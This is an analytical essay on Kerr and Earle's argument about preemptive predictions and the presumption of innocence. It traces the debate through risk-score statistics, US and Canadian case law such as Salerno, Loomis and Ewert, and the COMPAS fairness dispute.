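# Kerr and Earle's "Prediction, Preemption, Presumption" and the debate on predictive algorithms

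## Risk scores, due process and Kerr's earlier work on prediction

Ian Kerr and Jessica Earle of the University of Ottawa published *Prediction, Preemption, Presumption*, an essay of a few pages, in the Stanford Law Review Online in September 2013. They argued that the main danger of big data, the computer analysis of very large collections of records, lies in what institutions do with its forecasts. A government or company that can predict how people will behave may restrict them before they have done anything. According to the University of Ottawa, Kerr joined its law faculty in 2000, became Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology in 2001, and also held appointments in medicine, philosophy and information studies. He died in August 2019. Earle was a student of law and international affairs when they wrote the essay.

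### How a risk score is built

A risk score is a number or category expressing how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend or default on a loan, based on data about other people. Suppose an agency that handles parole, the early release of prisoners under supervision, collects the records of 1,000 people it released some years ago and finds that the police rearrested 400 of them within two years. Its analysts look for facts, known on the day of release, that were more common among those 400 than among the other 600. They choose a few and weight each by how strongly it correlated with rearrest: two points for a first arrest before the age of 21, one point for each earlier conviction up to four, and one point for having no job to go to. Somebody then picks a cut-off, say five points. Of the 1,000 people, 200 had at least five points, and the police rearrested 130 of them. The agency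 labels five points and above "high risk", and a prisoner who comes up for parole tomorrow with six points gets the label.

The 65 per cent behind that label is the rearrest rate among 200 other people. Seventy of them had no further arrest, and the score cannot show whether the new prisoner resembles those 70 or the 130 who were rearrested. If the agency lowered the cut-off to four points, the label might cover 350 people, 200 of whom were later rearrested. The agency would then miss 200 rearrests instead of 270, but it would also label 150 people who had no further arrest, up from 70. Statistics cannot settle which cut-off is better, because the answer depends on how much worse one thinks it is to hold a harmless person than to release a dangerous one. Newer systems use many more factors and a computer finds the weights, but someone still has to choose what to predict and where to set the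 cut-off.

Forecasts of this sort are much older than big data. Moore's *Purblind Justice*, an essay on the ethics of prediction in criminal justice, called them commonplace, because a judge who sets bail considers whether the defendant will flee or commit another crime. According to Ariela Gross's *History, Race, and Prediction*, statistical versions began with parole and spread to longer sentences for supposedly high-risk offenders (with past convictions used as a proxy for future danger), to sentencing guidelines, and to the profiles that officers used to pick out hijackers in the 1960s and drug couriers in the 1980s. Gross reported that eight US states, as well as jurisdictions in Canada and the United Kingdom, used the LSI-R, a standard risk assessment for offenders.

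### What a criminal court may presume

Due process is the legal requirement that an authority follow fair procedures before taking away a person's liberty or entitlements. In the United States, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments guarantee it. A criminal defendant can expect notice of the charge, a hearing before an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, a chance to question the prosecution's witnesses and, in most cases, a way to appeal. Under the presumption of innocence, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, the defendant does not have to prove anything, and jurors may not count the arrest or the charge as evidence of guilt. In Canada, section 11(d) of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees this presumption.

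These rules fit a dispute about a past act. A defendant can answer an accusation with an alibi, a witness or a flaw in the laboratory report, but it is much less clear how anyone could answer the claim that they belong to a group of whom 65 per cent get into trouble. The presumption of innocence is also narrow as a rule of law. The US Supreme Court held in *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979) that it allocates the burden of proof at trial and has no bearing on the rights of people detained before their trial begins. Parole boards deal with people whom a court has already convicted. Read strictly, then, the presumption does not cover some of the decisions in which officials rely most on risk scores, so Kerr and Earle would need to read it more broadly, as a moral limit on what anyone may assume about other people.

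This reflects the difference between punishing crime and preventing it. A state can punish an offence *ex post* (after the fact), once it has been proved, or act *ex ante* (beforehand) because an offence is likely. Beyleveld and Brownsword's examples of preventive measures in *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling, smart prediction* (2019) range from DNA profiling to spikes that deter rough sleepers and supermarket trolleys that lock when taken out of bounds. Drawing on the criminal law scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, they explain that prevention is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence because it may require officials to step in before they have reasonable suspicion, on weaker evidence than a court would want, or against innocent people.

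Beyleveld and Brownsword themselves raise a serious reply to this worry. Prevention doesn't condemn anyone, so if keeping a risky person off the street is closer to quarantine than to a conviction, a safeguard against wrongful conviction may not apply. Their answer draws on the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that anyone who acts must value the conditions that make action possible, such as life and accurate information, and must therefore respect those conditions in everyone else. That duty binds the state whether it is punishing or preventing. The answer is only as strong as Gewirth's argument, and they acknowledge that sceptics dispute its steps. But the quarantine comparison is also weak, because a prisoner denied parole over a high risk score stays in the same cell even if the board calls its decision preventive.

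### From digital locks to Holmes

Kerr came to the subject through copyright. Digital locks are technical measures by which copyright owners stop people from using a song, film or e-book in ways the owners do not want. In 2010 a Canadian bill, C-32, proposed to prohibit breaking them. Kerr (2010) objected on moral grounds in *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue*, writing that "the preemption of wrongdoing does not a virtuous person make." He argued that locks permit as well as restrict, since whoever holds the key sets the terms on which everyone else may act, and software applies those terms automatically. If such locks spread through ordinary life, he argued, people would lose the practice in making choices that they need to develop practical wisdom.

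The law and technology scholar Karen Levy retold the argument in Jotwell's *Ian Kerr 1965-2019*, a memorial symposium in an online journal of legal reviews. Kerr took some of his examples from his own life. As a boy he had driven go-carts at Disneyland that could not crash, and as an adult he had carried his groceries several hundred metres to his car because the trolley from Loblaws, a Canadian supermarket, would not roll past the property line. Levy also made the political point that a lock enforces whatever conduct protects the lock-maker's property, which may not be what citizens would agree on if asked.

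This objection is more convincing for shopping trolleys than for grave harms. Hardly anyone would keep a murder possible so that the would-be murderer could have the merit of refraining, and Kerr was objecting to a "widespread" strategy of locks backed by the state rather than to each lock. Beyleveld and Brownsword also decline to reject such technology outright, and would let a community authorise it where it is compatible with the community's moral principles. A lock also differs from a risk score in requiring no belief about the individual, since the trolley stops for every customer. A parole board that relies on a score treats one prisoner differently from another because of a belief about what that prisoner will do. Kerr needed an argument about prediction to object to that.

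Kerr started from Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., an American judge who later joined the US Supreme Court. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes argued that people pay lawyers because judges command the force of the state and people want to know when it will be used against them. To separate law from morality, he told his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. This man "does not care two straws" for legal axioms, but he wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do to him. Holmes defined law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He saw a legal duty as a prediction that a court will make you suffer if you do or omit certain things. The duty to keep a contract, for example, means that you will have to pay damages if you break it.

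Kerr had used Holmes's bad man before. In a 2007 article on police sniffer dogs, he and his student Jena McGill compared courts that ignore the moral side of a privacy violation to the bad man, as Ryan Calo recalled in the Jotwell symposium. That article used the figure to criticize the courts, while "Prediction, Preemption, Presumption" (2013) used him as a standard to measure against.

### The 2013 chapter

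The subtitle of Kerr's (2013) chapter *Prediction, Pre-Emption, Presumption*, "The Path of Law After the Computational Turn", adapts Holmes's title, "The Path of the Law". The computational turn is the growing reliance of governments and businesses on machine analysis of data. The chapter contains the three kinds of prediction that Kerr's essay with Earle set out later that year.

Kerr begins by considering whom prediction serves. In Holmes's account, the bad man or his lawyer predicts what the court will do. The prediction takes the point of view of the person facing the law and helps him decide, for example, whether to sign a contract. Kerr then observes that this arrangement is giving way to "machines making predictions about individuals for the benefit of institutions".

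He then turns to what institutions will want to do with such forecasts. If predictions seem efficient and reliable, that appearance may come to justify shifting the legal order from penalties after the act to preventive measures before it. This worry applies even if the forecasts are wrong, as long as they seem reliable. *The (Un)Modeled World* (2025), a paper on machine learning and law, argues that fears of a complete technological takeover of law are exaggerated, because machines learn only from regular patterns in fairly stable surroundings and people innovate. That may be right, but it doesn't remove the worry, because a parole board that trusts a mediocre score will keep people in prison just as it would if the score were good.

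In Kerr's view, "actuarial justice" would replace the presumptions and procedures of a system built on retribution, the idea that the state may punish people only for what they have done. Actuaries are statisticians who set insurance premiums by sorting customers into classes by expected cost, without regard to blame. Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon applied the idea to criminal justice in two articles of 1992 and 1994, as Feeley recalled in *Reflexiones sobre los orígenes de la justicia actuarial*. They used the name "the new penology" for a drift from judging individual offenders towards managing groups by their level of risk. Slingeneyer (2007), in *The new penology*, treats the concept as a framework for analysing changes in how officials talk about punishment, what techniques they use and what they aim at, so it was a tool for observers rather than a programme that a government had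 adopted.

Bernard Harcourt, whom Beyleveld and Brownsword quote at length, gave a similar warning before Kerr's chapter. He cautioned in 2007 that the apparent success of predictive instruments was making the theories of punishment that suit them seem natural, so that technical knowledge was shaping justice without anyone having decided that it should. Gross's history also suggests that the change was slower than Kerr implies by calling it a turn, because parole boards were making predictions about individuals for the benefit of institutions long before anyone spoke of big data. Kerr added the comparison with Holmes and, with it, a question about the predictions themselves.

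In his chapter in *Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn*, Kerr asked whether law ought to limit the kinds of presumptions and predictions that institutions may make about people "without their involvement or participation". He thought that improving the design of the systems would not be enough, because the presumption of innocence reflects an older insight that some assumptions about people should be off limits. His wording leaves two remedies open. One is a right to see and challenge a prediction, which would address the lack of participation. But if the assumption itself is the problem, participation cannot fix it, and the law would need to ban some forecasts, or some uses of them, however accurate they are. The publisher's description of the book equates due process with the right to contest how profiling systems categorise people. Kerr did not choose between the two remedies.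 He wrote that the chapter "does not offer concrete solutions" and hoped that it would prompt research on when prediction is permissible at all.

Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who edited that book with Katja de Vries, returned to the chapter in 2019 for the Jotwell symposium. She took from it that it matters who gets to predict whose actions. She had long thought Holmes relevant to predictive analytics, but Kerr persuaded her that it was wrong to treat him as its forerunner. She could see how easily one might do so, because Holmes had written that the future of legal study belonged to "the man of statistics" and that the life of the law has been experience rather than logic, which sounds much like machine learning from data. But Holmes wanted citizens to be able to foresee what courts would do. Hildebrandt called it "turning the Rule of Law inside out" when an authority refuses parole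 because of a data-driven forecast, since the authority is then foreseeing what a citizen will do while the citizen is left uninformed.

Hildebrandt was writing in tribute to a friend, and other readers have taken the opposite view. Grant and Wischik (2020) base a whole book, *On the path to AI*, on the analogy between machine learning and Holmes's idea of law as prophecy from experience. The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Grant and Wischik compare methods, and the methods are alike, since Holmes's lawyer and the parole analyst both reason from past cases to the next one. Hildebrandt's point is about where people stand in relation to the prediction, and Holmes's text supports her. His lawyer predicts from published reports, treatises and statutes, which anyone can read. The client decides what to do with the forecast and, if it proves wrong, bears the consequences of a risk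 he chose to take. A prisoner with six points made no such choice, may never see the records behind the score, and suffers if the forecast is mistaken. Still, who predicts whom does not by itself determine who gains. A defendant whom a judge releases because of a low score benefits from a prediction that an institution made for its own purposes.

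## The argument of the 2013 essay

Kerr and Earle shortened the argument of Kerr's chapter and recast it as an argument about privacy. They wrote the essay for a symposium that the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, organised with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The organisers asked for 1,500 to 2,000 words in a readable style and suggested questions such as whether de-identification (removing names and other identifying details from records) can reduce privacy risks enough, and what role consent should play. The law review published 11 papers on 3 September 2013, a week before a workshop in Washington. The organisers had scheduled the event long before Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency that June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Stanford Law Review Online Unveils Compelling New Papers* (2013).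 The workshop programme, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Big Data and Privacy*, lists Earle on the panel about government use of data.

Polonetsky and Tene (2013) opened the issue with *Privacy and Big Data*, in which they proposed weighing the risks of big data against its benefits, taking into account who gains, what they gain and how certain the gain is. Kerr and Earle criticised an earlier essay by the same two writers, *Privacy in the Age of Big Data*. They praised it as meticulous but thought it typical of writing on privacy that mistakenly treated the problem as if it lay in the data. The debate was then about which information counts as personal, whether an organisation has removed the identifying details, whether people have consented, and whether the organisation has collected more than it needs. A lender could follow the rules on all these points, with a borrower's valid consent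 to each record it holds, and still turn him down because of what strangers with similar records did.

### Three kinds of prediction

Kerr and Earle sort predictions by purpose. A consequential prediction estimates what will follow from a person's own action, so that the person can choose better. Their model is Holmes's lawyer advising a client, and they add doctors and accountants as further examples. A preferential prediction estimates what a person will like. Their examples are Amazon's book recommendations and Apple's iTunes Genius, which suggested songs. The usual aim of these predictions is to sell something.

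A preemptive prediction is one that somebody deliberately uses to narrow another person's future options. It estimates what will happen if an institution allows or forbids someone to act, usually from the standpoint of a state or company. Kerr and Earle's examples are a no-fly list that keeps suspected terrorists off aeroplanes, software that helps decide how closely to supervise people on parole, and companies that search large data sets for job candidates where they once relied on CVs and interviews. They say that their three kinds of prediction do not cover every possible purpose. They thought most earlier work on big data and privacy had dealt with the first two kinds, and they wrote about the third.

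### From prediction to preemption

Kerr and Earle draw on the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, whose *Risk Society* appeared in English in 1992, to explain why institutions would want to restrict people in advance. Beck thought that modern societies were reorganising themselves in response to risk, though he did not claim that life had become more dangerous. He described risk as a way to "foresee and control the future consequences of human action". The argument depends on the link between foreseeing and controlling. Once people think of a harm as foreseeable, a forecast of it becomes a reason to step in, and an official who ignores the forecast can expect blame if the harm occurs. Companies can also make money by finding risks that a customer would pay to avoid.

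Kerr and Earle therefore expect preemption to spread well beyond crime. They report that some lenders were starting to set interest rates for people without a credit history from thousands of indicators, including whether an applicant had financially secure friends on Facebook. Governments were using similar methods to decide who should get food stamps or Medicaid (US health cover for people on low incomes) and where to send social workers for young people at risk. Beck's theory makes the temptation to preempt plausible, but the last example shows that a forecast of harm need not lead to a restriction, since a visit from a good social worker may give a teenager more options.

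Kerr and Earle's main example of the harm done by preemption is the no-fly list. Before such lists existed, they write, even a high-risk traveller could board a plane unless the government had good reason to believe he was committing an offence. With a list, officials no longer need that evidence: "Prediction simply replaces the need for proof." To prove a crime, a prosecutor must show that a particular person did something and, for most serious offences, did it with a certain state of mind. The law professor Daniel Solove made a related point on his blog TeachPrivacy about *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The visions the police rely on show the killing but not the killer's state of mind, which is also part of what makes it a crime.

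Kerr and Earle's illustration is less clear than their principle. They do not identify any list that an algorithm compiled, and a list that officials draw up from intelligence files may rest on real evidence about the named person, even if that person never gets to see it. They also quote President George W. Bush's 2002 speech in favour of striking at threats before they emerge, as an example of preemption "taken to its logical extreme". But a president deciding whether to go to war has no trial to bypass, so the comparison adds little to their argument about lenders and parole boards.

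### From the presumption of innocence to a limit on assumptions

In the third part of the essay, Kerr and Earle say they look at privacy "with a telescope rather than a microscope". They accept that lawyers usually read the presumption of innocence narrowly, as one of the safeguards that make up due process. All these safeguards, they argue, restrict what a government may presume about a person without evidence that it has tested in that person's presence and with their participation. Privacy restricts what others may know about us. On this reading, the safeguards and privacy both belong to a wider moral idea that there should be limits on what people may assume about one another, partly to prevent unjustified exclusion from social life.

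Kerr and Earle extend this idea to companies, arguing that employers and sellers owe employees and customers full information, a hearing, answers to their questions and some form of redress. A company that rejects an applicant because of a forecast, without telling her what the forecast was, would breach those duties much as a court would if it convicted her in her absence.

This is the weakest step in the argument. The presumption of innocence is strict because the state can imprison people and condemn them as criminals, powers that a bookshop or a landlord lacks. Private dealings also rely on untested assumptions, as when an insurer charges a new driver more. Kerr and Earle partly address this difficulty by saying that boundaries matter most where "important life chances" are at stake, which would cover a job or a loan but not a song recommendation. Their answer still gives no test for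 telling a permissible assumption about a job applicant from an impermissible one.

### What changed between the draft and the published text

In an earlier draft, apparently from July 2013, Kerr and Earle wrote that preemptive decision-making "can circumvent" the requirement to let people observe, understand, take part in and respond to what others gather and decide about them. In the published essay, they described an actual effect rather than a possible one, writing that such a strategy "renders individuals unable" to do these things.

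Most of their other revisions made claims more cautious. In the draft they wrote that no-fly lists in general remove the need for evidence, but in print they limited this claim to lists that use predictive algorithms. They also conceded in print that companies' duties are not constitutional ones. They replaced a quotation from the communications scholar Oscar Gandy, which said that applying statistics to more and more decisions widens inequality, with a milder sentence of his about "some uses" of statistics.

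The draft's wording is easier to defend. A parole board can use a risk score and also disclose it, explain it and listen to the prisoner's objections. If preemption always made it impossible to respond, the right to contest predictions that Kerr and Earle demand on the next page could never work. One can read the published sentence more charitably, as describing what happens when institutions adopt preemption everywhere and nobody knows which forecasts are affecting them. Later writers have developed a deeper reason to doubt that people can answer a prediction.

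### Two demands

Kerr and Earle conclude that people must be able to scrutinise and contest the predictions that institutions use to restrict them, and that there must be boundaries on what institutions may assume. They present the right to contest as part of the broader demand for boundaries, though a legislature could grant either without the other.

Suppose the board gives the prisoner with six points on the parole agency's scale, where five points means "high risk", the whole file, the weights, a lawyer, a hearing, written reasons and an appeal. He shows that one of the convictions belongs to another man with the same name. His score drops to five, and the board keeps him in prison. It has fully honoured his right to contest, but it is still holding him because of what 200 other people did. Now suppose a statute forbids parole boards to refuse release on the basis of a score alone, but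 gives prisoners no access to their files. The statute limits prediction, and he benefits from it without seeing his score. But if the board has other reasons to refuse him, and one of them is the namesake's conviction, he cannot correct the mistake.

In the philosophy of machine learning, Huang and Grote (2026) draw a similar line between contestability and justification in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They call a decision contestable if the person affected has enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke it, whereas justification concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, for the whole population it covers. They also observe that developers and authorities have the burden of proving that a model is reliable, but a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself. This matters a good deal for Kerr and Earle, because the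 presumption of innocence puts the burden on the accuser, while a right to contest, on its own, puts it on the person whom the institution has already marked as a risk.

How much a person can contest also depends on what the decision-maker is trying to find out. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes three decisions: the one the true facts would call for, the best one given accurate information about the person, and the one actually made with the information on file. In two of its examples, a school wants to know whether a student cheated and a bank wants to know whether a borrower will repay. Both the student and the borrower can correct a wrong record or challenge the model. The student might also prove that she did not cheat, but the borrower cannot prove today that he will repay.

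Matsumi and Solove (2025), in *The Prediction Society*, call this unfalsifiability. Nobody can show that a forecast is false until the time it refers to has come, so a legal right to correct inaccurate data does not cover it. They add that acting on a forecast can make it impossible to test, because if a parole board never releases a man, no one will learn whether he would have reoffended. According to a review of their draft in Jotwell, they want the law to let people escape unverifiable predictions and to make predictions expire. Expiry is a modest limit on prediction, and it would help even someone who never found a mistake in their file.

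### Would a better tool answer the objection?

Suppose a government screens 10,000 people, of whom 300 would commit a serious offence in the next year without intervention. Its first tool catches 60 per cent of those 300 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 9,700. A later tool catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent.

| | First tool | Later tool |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend, flagged | 180 | 270 |
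| Would not offend, flagged | 970 | 97 |
| Total flagged | 1,150 | 367 |
| Share of flagged people who would offend | 16% | 74% |
| Would offend, missed | 120 | 30 |

The first tool wrongly flags only 10 per cent of harmless people, but they outnumber future offenders by about 32 to one, so it produces more than five false flags for every correct one. If the government detained everyone the tool flagged, most of the detainees would be harmless.

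Much of that complaint no longer applies to the later tool. It wrongly flags a tenth as many people and prevents more crime, and most of the people it flags would offend. Anyone who objects to preemption because the forecasts are poor should be largely satisfied, and it would be unreasonable to treat the two tools as morally equal. Kerr and Earle object partly on these grounds, since they criticize officials making decisions on thin evidence.

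But the improvement may make things worse for the 97 harmless people still on the list. An official who knows that the tool is right about three times in four will be less inclined to listen to them, and they can't point to anything that separates them from the other 270. A right to contest would help people whose records contain mistakes, but not someone with an accurate record who would not have offended. The 74 per cent figure is also hard to keep checking, because the government has to measure it on people it left alone. Once it starts detaining everyone the tool flags, it stops finding out which of them would have offended. Matsumi and Solove describe this problem.

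A perfect tool would flag all 300 and nobody else, leaving no errors to contest. But the 300 would still have done nothing when the government restricted them, and some might not yet have thought of the crime. If that is a reason to leave them alone, or at least not to jail them, it is a reason to limit prediction however accurate it becomes. Otherwise, the presumption of innocence was only ever a precaution against mistakes, and a government with good enough forecasts could do without it. Kerr and Earle clearly take the first view, but they assert it more than they argue for it, and it gets harder to hold as the predicted offence gets worse.

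### One score, several uses

The three kinds of prediction look less distinct when a single estimate can serve as all three. Suppose a bank estimates that a customer has a 70 per cent chance of running out of money before payday. The prediction is consequential if the bank's app warns her so that she can put off a purchase. It is preferential if the marketing department uses it to guess that she would like a loan, and preemptive if the credit department uses it to cut her card limit. Because the calculation is the same in each case, the bank could not tell from a law against preemptive predictions which calculations to stop making.

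The best reply is that Kerr and Earle were classifying purposes. They introduce the three kinds as purposes that predictions serve, and they define the preemptive kind by how somebody uses it. A law could follow them by letting the bank calculate the figure and show it to the customer but forbidding the credit department to act on it. Such a rule would make sense, though it would be harder to enforce than a ban on the calculation, because a regulator would have to watch every department that can see the figure.

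The reply leaves a smaller problem. Kerr and Earle's definition requires an intention to narrow someone's options, which hiring, one of their own examples, may not involve. An employer who searches a data set for the best candidate is trying to fill a post, and may give no thought to the people they pass over. Hiring fits much better if a prediction counts as preemptive when an institution relies on it to deny a person something important, whatever the institution intends. That definition would also cover the refusal of benefits, where the official may only be trying to stay within a budget.

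### Detention for predicted dangerousness

The argument also has a legal weakness. Kerr and Earle derive a general limit on assumptions from the presumption of innocence, but the US Supreme Court had twice refused to extend the presumption that far. In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), people awaiting trial in a federal jail in New York challenged body searches, limits on books and parcels, and having to share rooms built for one. The lower courts reasoned that the jail had to treat these people as innocent, and so had to show a compelling need for any restriction beyond confinement itself. Justice William Rehnquist answered that the presumption concerns proof at trial and gives detainees no such right. The case was about conditions in jail, and he noted that the decision to detain people was not at issue.

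The U.S. Supreme Court considered preventive detention in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). The Bail Reform Act of 1984 allowed federal judges to jail people charged with certain serious crimes if no conditions of release would reasonably assure the safety of others. Prosecutors had used the Act against Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro, whom they described as the boss and a captain of the Genovese crime family. An appeals court held that due process forbids locking people up simply to prevent future crimes, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. Rehnquist wrote for the majority that detention under the Act was regulation rather than punishment, and repeated the court's earlier statement that there is "nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct".

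The safeguards that persuaded the majority resemble those Kerr and Earle later asked for. The accused could have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine government witnesses. Prosecutors had to prove dangerousness by clear and convincing evidence, and the judge had to give written reasons, which a higher court could review immediately. American law had therefore given people a right to contest preemptive predictions a quarter of a century before the essay, while still allowing their use.

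The best reply is in Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime, much of it at night. By the majority's reasoning, Congress could then impose a curfew on everyone without a job and call it regulation. He also considered a defendant whom a judge finds dangerous but a jury later acquits. The government must release him, although the forecast has not changed. But the defendant was just as innocent before the trial, Marshall argued, so the government must be treating the charge itself as evidence against him. He added that the government had stopped treating Cafaro as a danger once Cafaro agreed to become an informant.

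Marshall lost, so his view is not the law. The R Street Institute's *The “Radical” Notion of the Presumption of Innocence* supports him on the history, arguing that the presumption once had practical force before trial and that American courts have since deprived it of that force. Kerr and Earle can also fairly say that they offered the wide presumption as a moral claim and conceded that lawyers read it narrowly. The two judgments show that American law does not accept the wide presumption, but they do not refute it as a moral claim.

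Even the majority required more than a prediction to justify detention. The Act applied only to people charged with particular serious crimes, and the government had to show probable cause that they had committed them. The court listed other cases in which officials may detain dangerous people without a conviction, including people with severe mental illness and enemy nationals in wartime, but it treated all of these as exceptions to a norm of liberty. These limits on prediction were much weaker than Kerr and Earle wanted.

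Justice John Paul Stevens also dissented, and thought that a criminal charge should carry no weight in judging how dangerous someone is. But he did not go as far as Marshall. He found it hard to accept that a government must stand by when it is virtually certain that a person is about to kill a group of innocent people, and he thought a brief detention might then be justified, whether or not the person had been charged with a crime.

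## The objection in the debate on criminal risk scores since 2014

Legal scholars cited Kerr and Earle's essay soon after it appeared, but only in passing. *Big Data and Due Process* (Crawford and Schultz 2014) cited it for two observations: that a prediction attaches a model of someone's personal information to them even if the model is wrong, and that governments and companies draw conclusions that go well beyond the data they hold. It also quoted Kerr's chapter as one of several earlier works that had applied due process to automated systems. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal 2019) has a footnote to a sentence about racial bias that lists the chapter, without discussion, among ten works that raised concerns about criminal risk assessment. None of these citations concerns the demand for limits on prediction, and they are poor evidence that Kerr and Earle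 influenced the later debate, which other people carried on mostly for their own reasons.

### Due process for private predictions

Crawford and Schultz saw a problem much like the one Kerr and Earle had described. The American retailer Target had worked out from purchases which of its customers were probably pregnant. Because Target had inferred this rather than collected it, privacy law did not require the company to tell the customers or ask their consent. Since nobody can say when data is collected what a company will later infer from it, Crawford and Schultz proposed to regulate how institutions use predictions to judge people. They called this "procedural data due process" and modelled it on the notice, hearing and impartial adjudicator of constitutional due process.

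Under their scheme, an employer who used search histories to rank job applicants would have to tell every applicant that it was doing so. The notice would cover what the employer was predicting and where the data came from, and would give applicants a way to get a record of how the system reached its result. Applicants could then examine the data and the logic and correct mistakes. If a company claimed trade secrecy, a neutral "data arbiter", perhaps the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would inspect the system on the applicant's behalf. The arbiter would also look for bias and financial interest, and check that the people who designed the system did not also run individual cases. More serious or stigmatising decisions would require more procedure.

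Crawford and Schultz saw that hearings would not help people who never learn of a decision, such as a tenant to whom a landlord's software never shows an advertisement. For such cases they preferred audits by public agencies. They also wrote that official oversight should extend to the fairness of the process and "not to the actual result". This position meets Kerr and Earle's demand for a right to contest predictions but does not address their demand for boundaries.

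Citron and Pasquale's *The Scored Society* (2014) proposed a larger role for regulators, who would test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy. Individuals could also challenge adverse decisions based on scores that miscategorised them. With regulatory testing, a rejected borrower would not have to find a model's faults herself, but it too places no limits on the use of fair and accurate scores.

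### Two courts consider risk tools

In February 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis, who was driving a car that someone had used in a shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The program rated him as high risk. The judge referred to the results and sentenced him to six years in prison.

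Loomis objected that the company kept its method secret, so he could not check that the score was accurate. He also argued that he was entitled to a sentence based on himself and not on a group, and that the program should not have considered his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his due process claim in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence (Villasenor and Foggo, *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing*, 2020).

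He could check little because, according to Katyal, Northpointe would not say how COMPAS, the program it developed, weighted the answers to its 137 questions. The company had disclosed only the number of questions and some of their content, such as whether anyone in the defendant's family had ever been arrested. Northpointe had designed the program in the late 1990s to help officials plan and manage cases, not to help judges sentence defendants. Villasenor and Foggo would let defendants see the whole method under a court order that protects the company's secrets. They would also require a saved copy of the software and data behind each score, since a program that keeps learning may have changed by the time an appeal is heard.

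Loomis lost, but the court held that judges may not use COMPAS scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and may not let a score determine the sentence. It also required every report containing the scores to include a written warning that, among other things, COMPAS identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals. These limits are close to what Kerr and Earle had asked for, but they are very hard to enforce, because a judge who has read "high risk" can always give the seriousness of the offence as the reason for a long sentence, and may sincerely believe it.

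Canadian courts and prisons also used such tools, but the Broadbent Institute's *Big Data and Criminal Justice* (2019) found that, apart from the LSI-R, little was publicly known about which tools they used or how they used them. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, had spent more than 30 years in federal custody. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. He argued that their developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people and that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

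In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada agreed with Ewert by seven votes to two. The court relied on a statute that requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is accurate. The service had known for years of concerns that the tools might be unreliable for Indigenous people, but had kept using them without checking. The majority rejected Ewert's Charter claims and did not order the service to abandon the tools. The service had to research them and change or drop any that proved unreliable for Indigenous people.

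The court made the prison service responsible for showing that its predictions were sound, which a right to contest them would not have given Ewert. The two dissenting judges thought the statute concerned accurate record-keeping and did not cover the tools themselves. Even on the majority's reading, a good validation study would have ended his case, and the prison service could then have held him based on the same scores.

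### How COMPAS became a dispute about race

In May 2016, shortly before the Wisconsin court ruled, the American news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Florida. It reported that black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. Both statements can be true. Suppose, for example, that police rearrest 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B.

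| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 750 | 250 |
| Of these, rearrested | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 250 | 750 |
| Of these, rearrested | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| All people not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 300 (60%) | 100 (14%) |

People with the same label are rearrested at the same rate in both groups, which is the kind of equality Northpointe claimed. But among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are about four times as likely as those in the other group to have been labelled high risk. ProPublica found this kind of inequality. As long as the groups have different rearrest rates and the score is imperfect, no adjustment can remove it without making the labels mean different things for the two groups.

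The dispute continues in Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), which re-examines ProPublica's data with methods meant to separate the effect of race from the effects of everything correlated with it. It finds racial bias in the data and finds that COMPAS-type models make it worse. It also questions the belief that a fairer model must be less accurate. Accuracy here means success in predicting rearrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on who offends. A correction that makes a model worse at predicting arrests may therefore make it better at predicting crime.

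This work is important, but it leads naturally to a better score. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, complained that writers on bias and secrecy tend to assume that courts may use a model once someone has disclosed it and removed the bias. She came to a view close to Kerr and Earle's without citing either. In the example above, 400 people who were never rearrested have the high-risk label. Equalising the error rates would change who is in that group, and perhaps how many, but would not settle whether a parole board should rely on the label at all.

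Defenders of risk scores could also use the argument about race. Villasenor and Foggo quote the law professor Sandra Mayson, who wrote in 2019 that in a racially unequal society any method of prediction carries past inequality into the future, a judge's hunch as much as an algorithm. If so, predictions would still be biased if judges made them without the algorithm.

### Judges predict anyway

A judge deciding on bail has to guess what the defendant will do, with or without a risk score. Anyone who wants to keep scores out of court therefore needs to explain why the judge's guess is preferable, when it may well be worse and nobody can inspect it. This objection is harder for Kerr and Earle to answer than any doubt about how they classify predictions.

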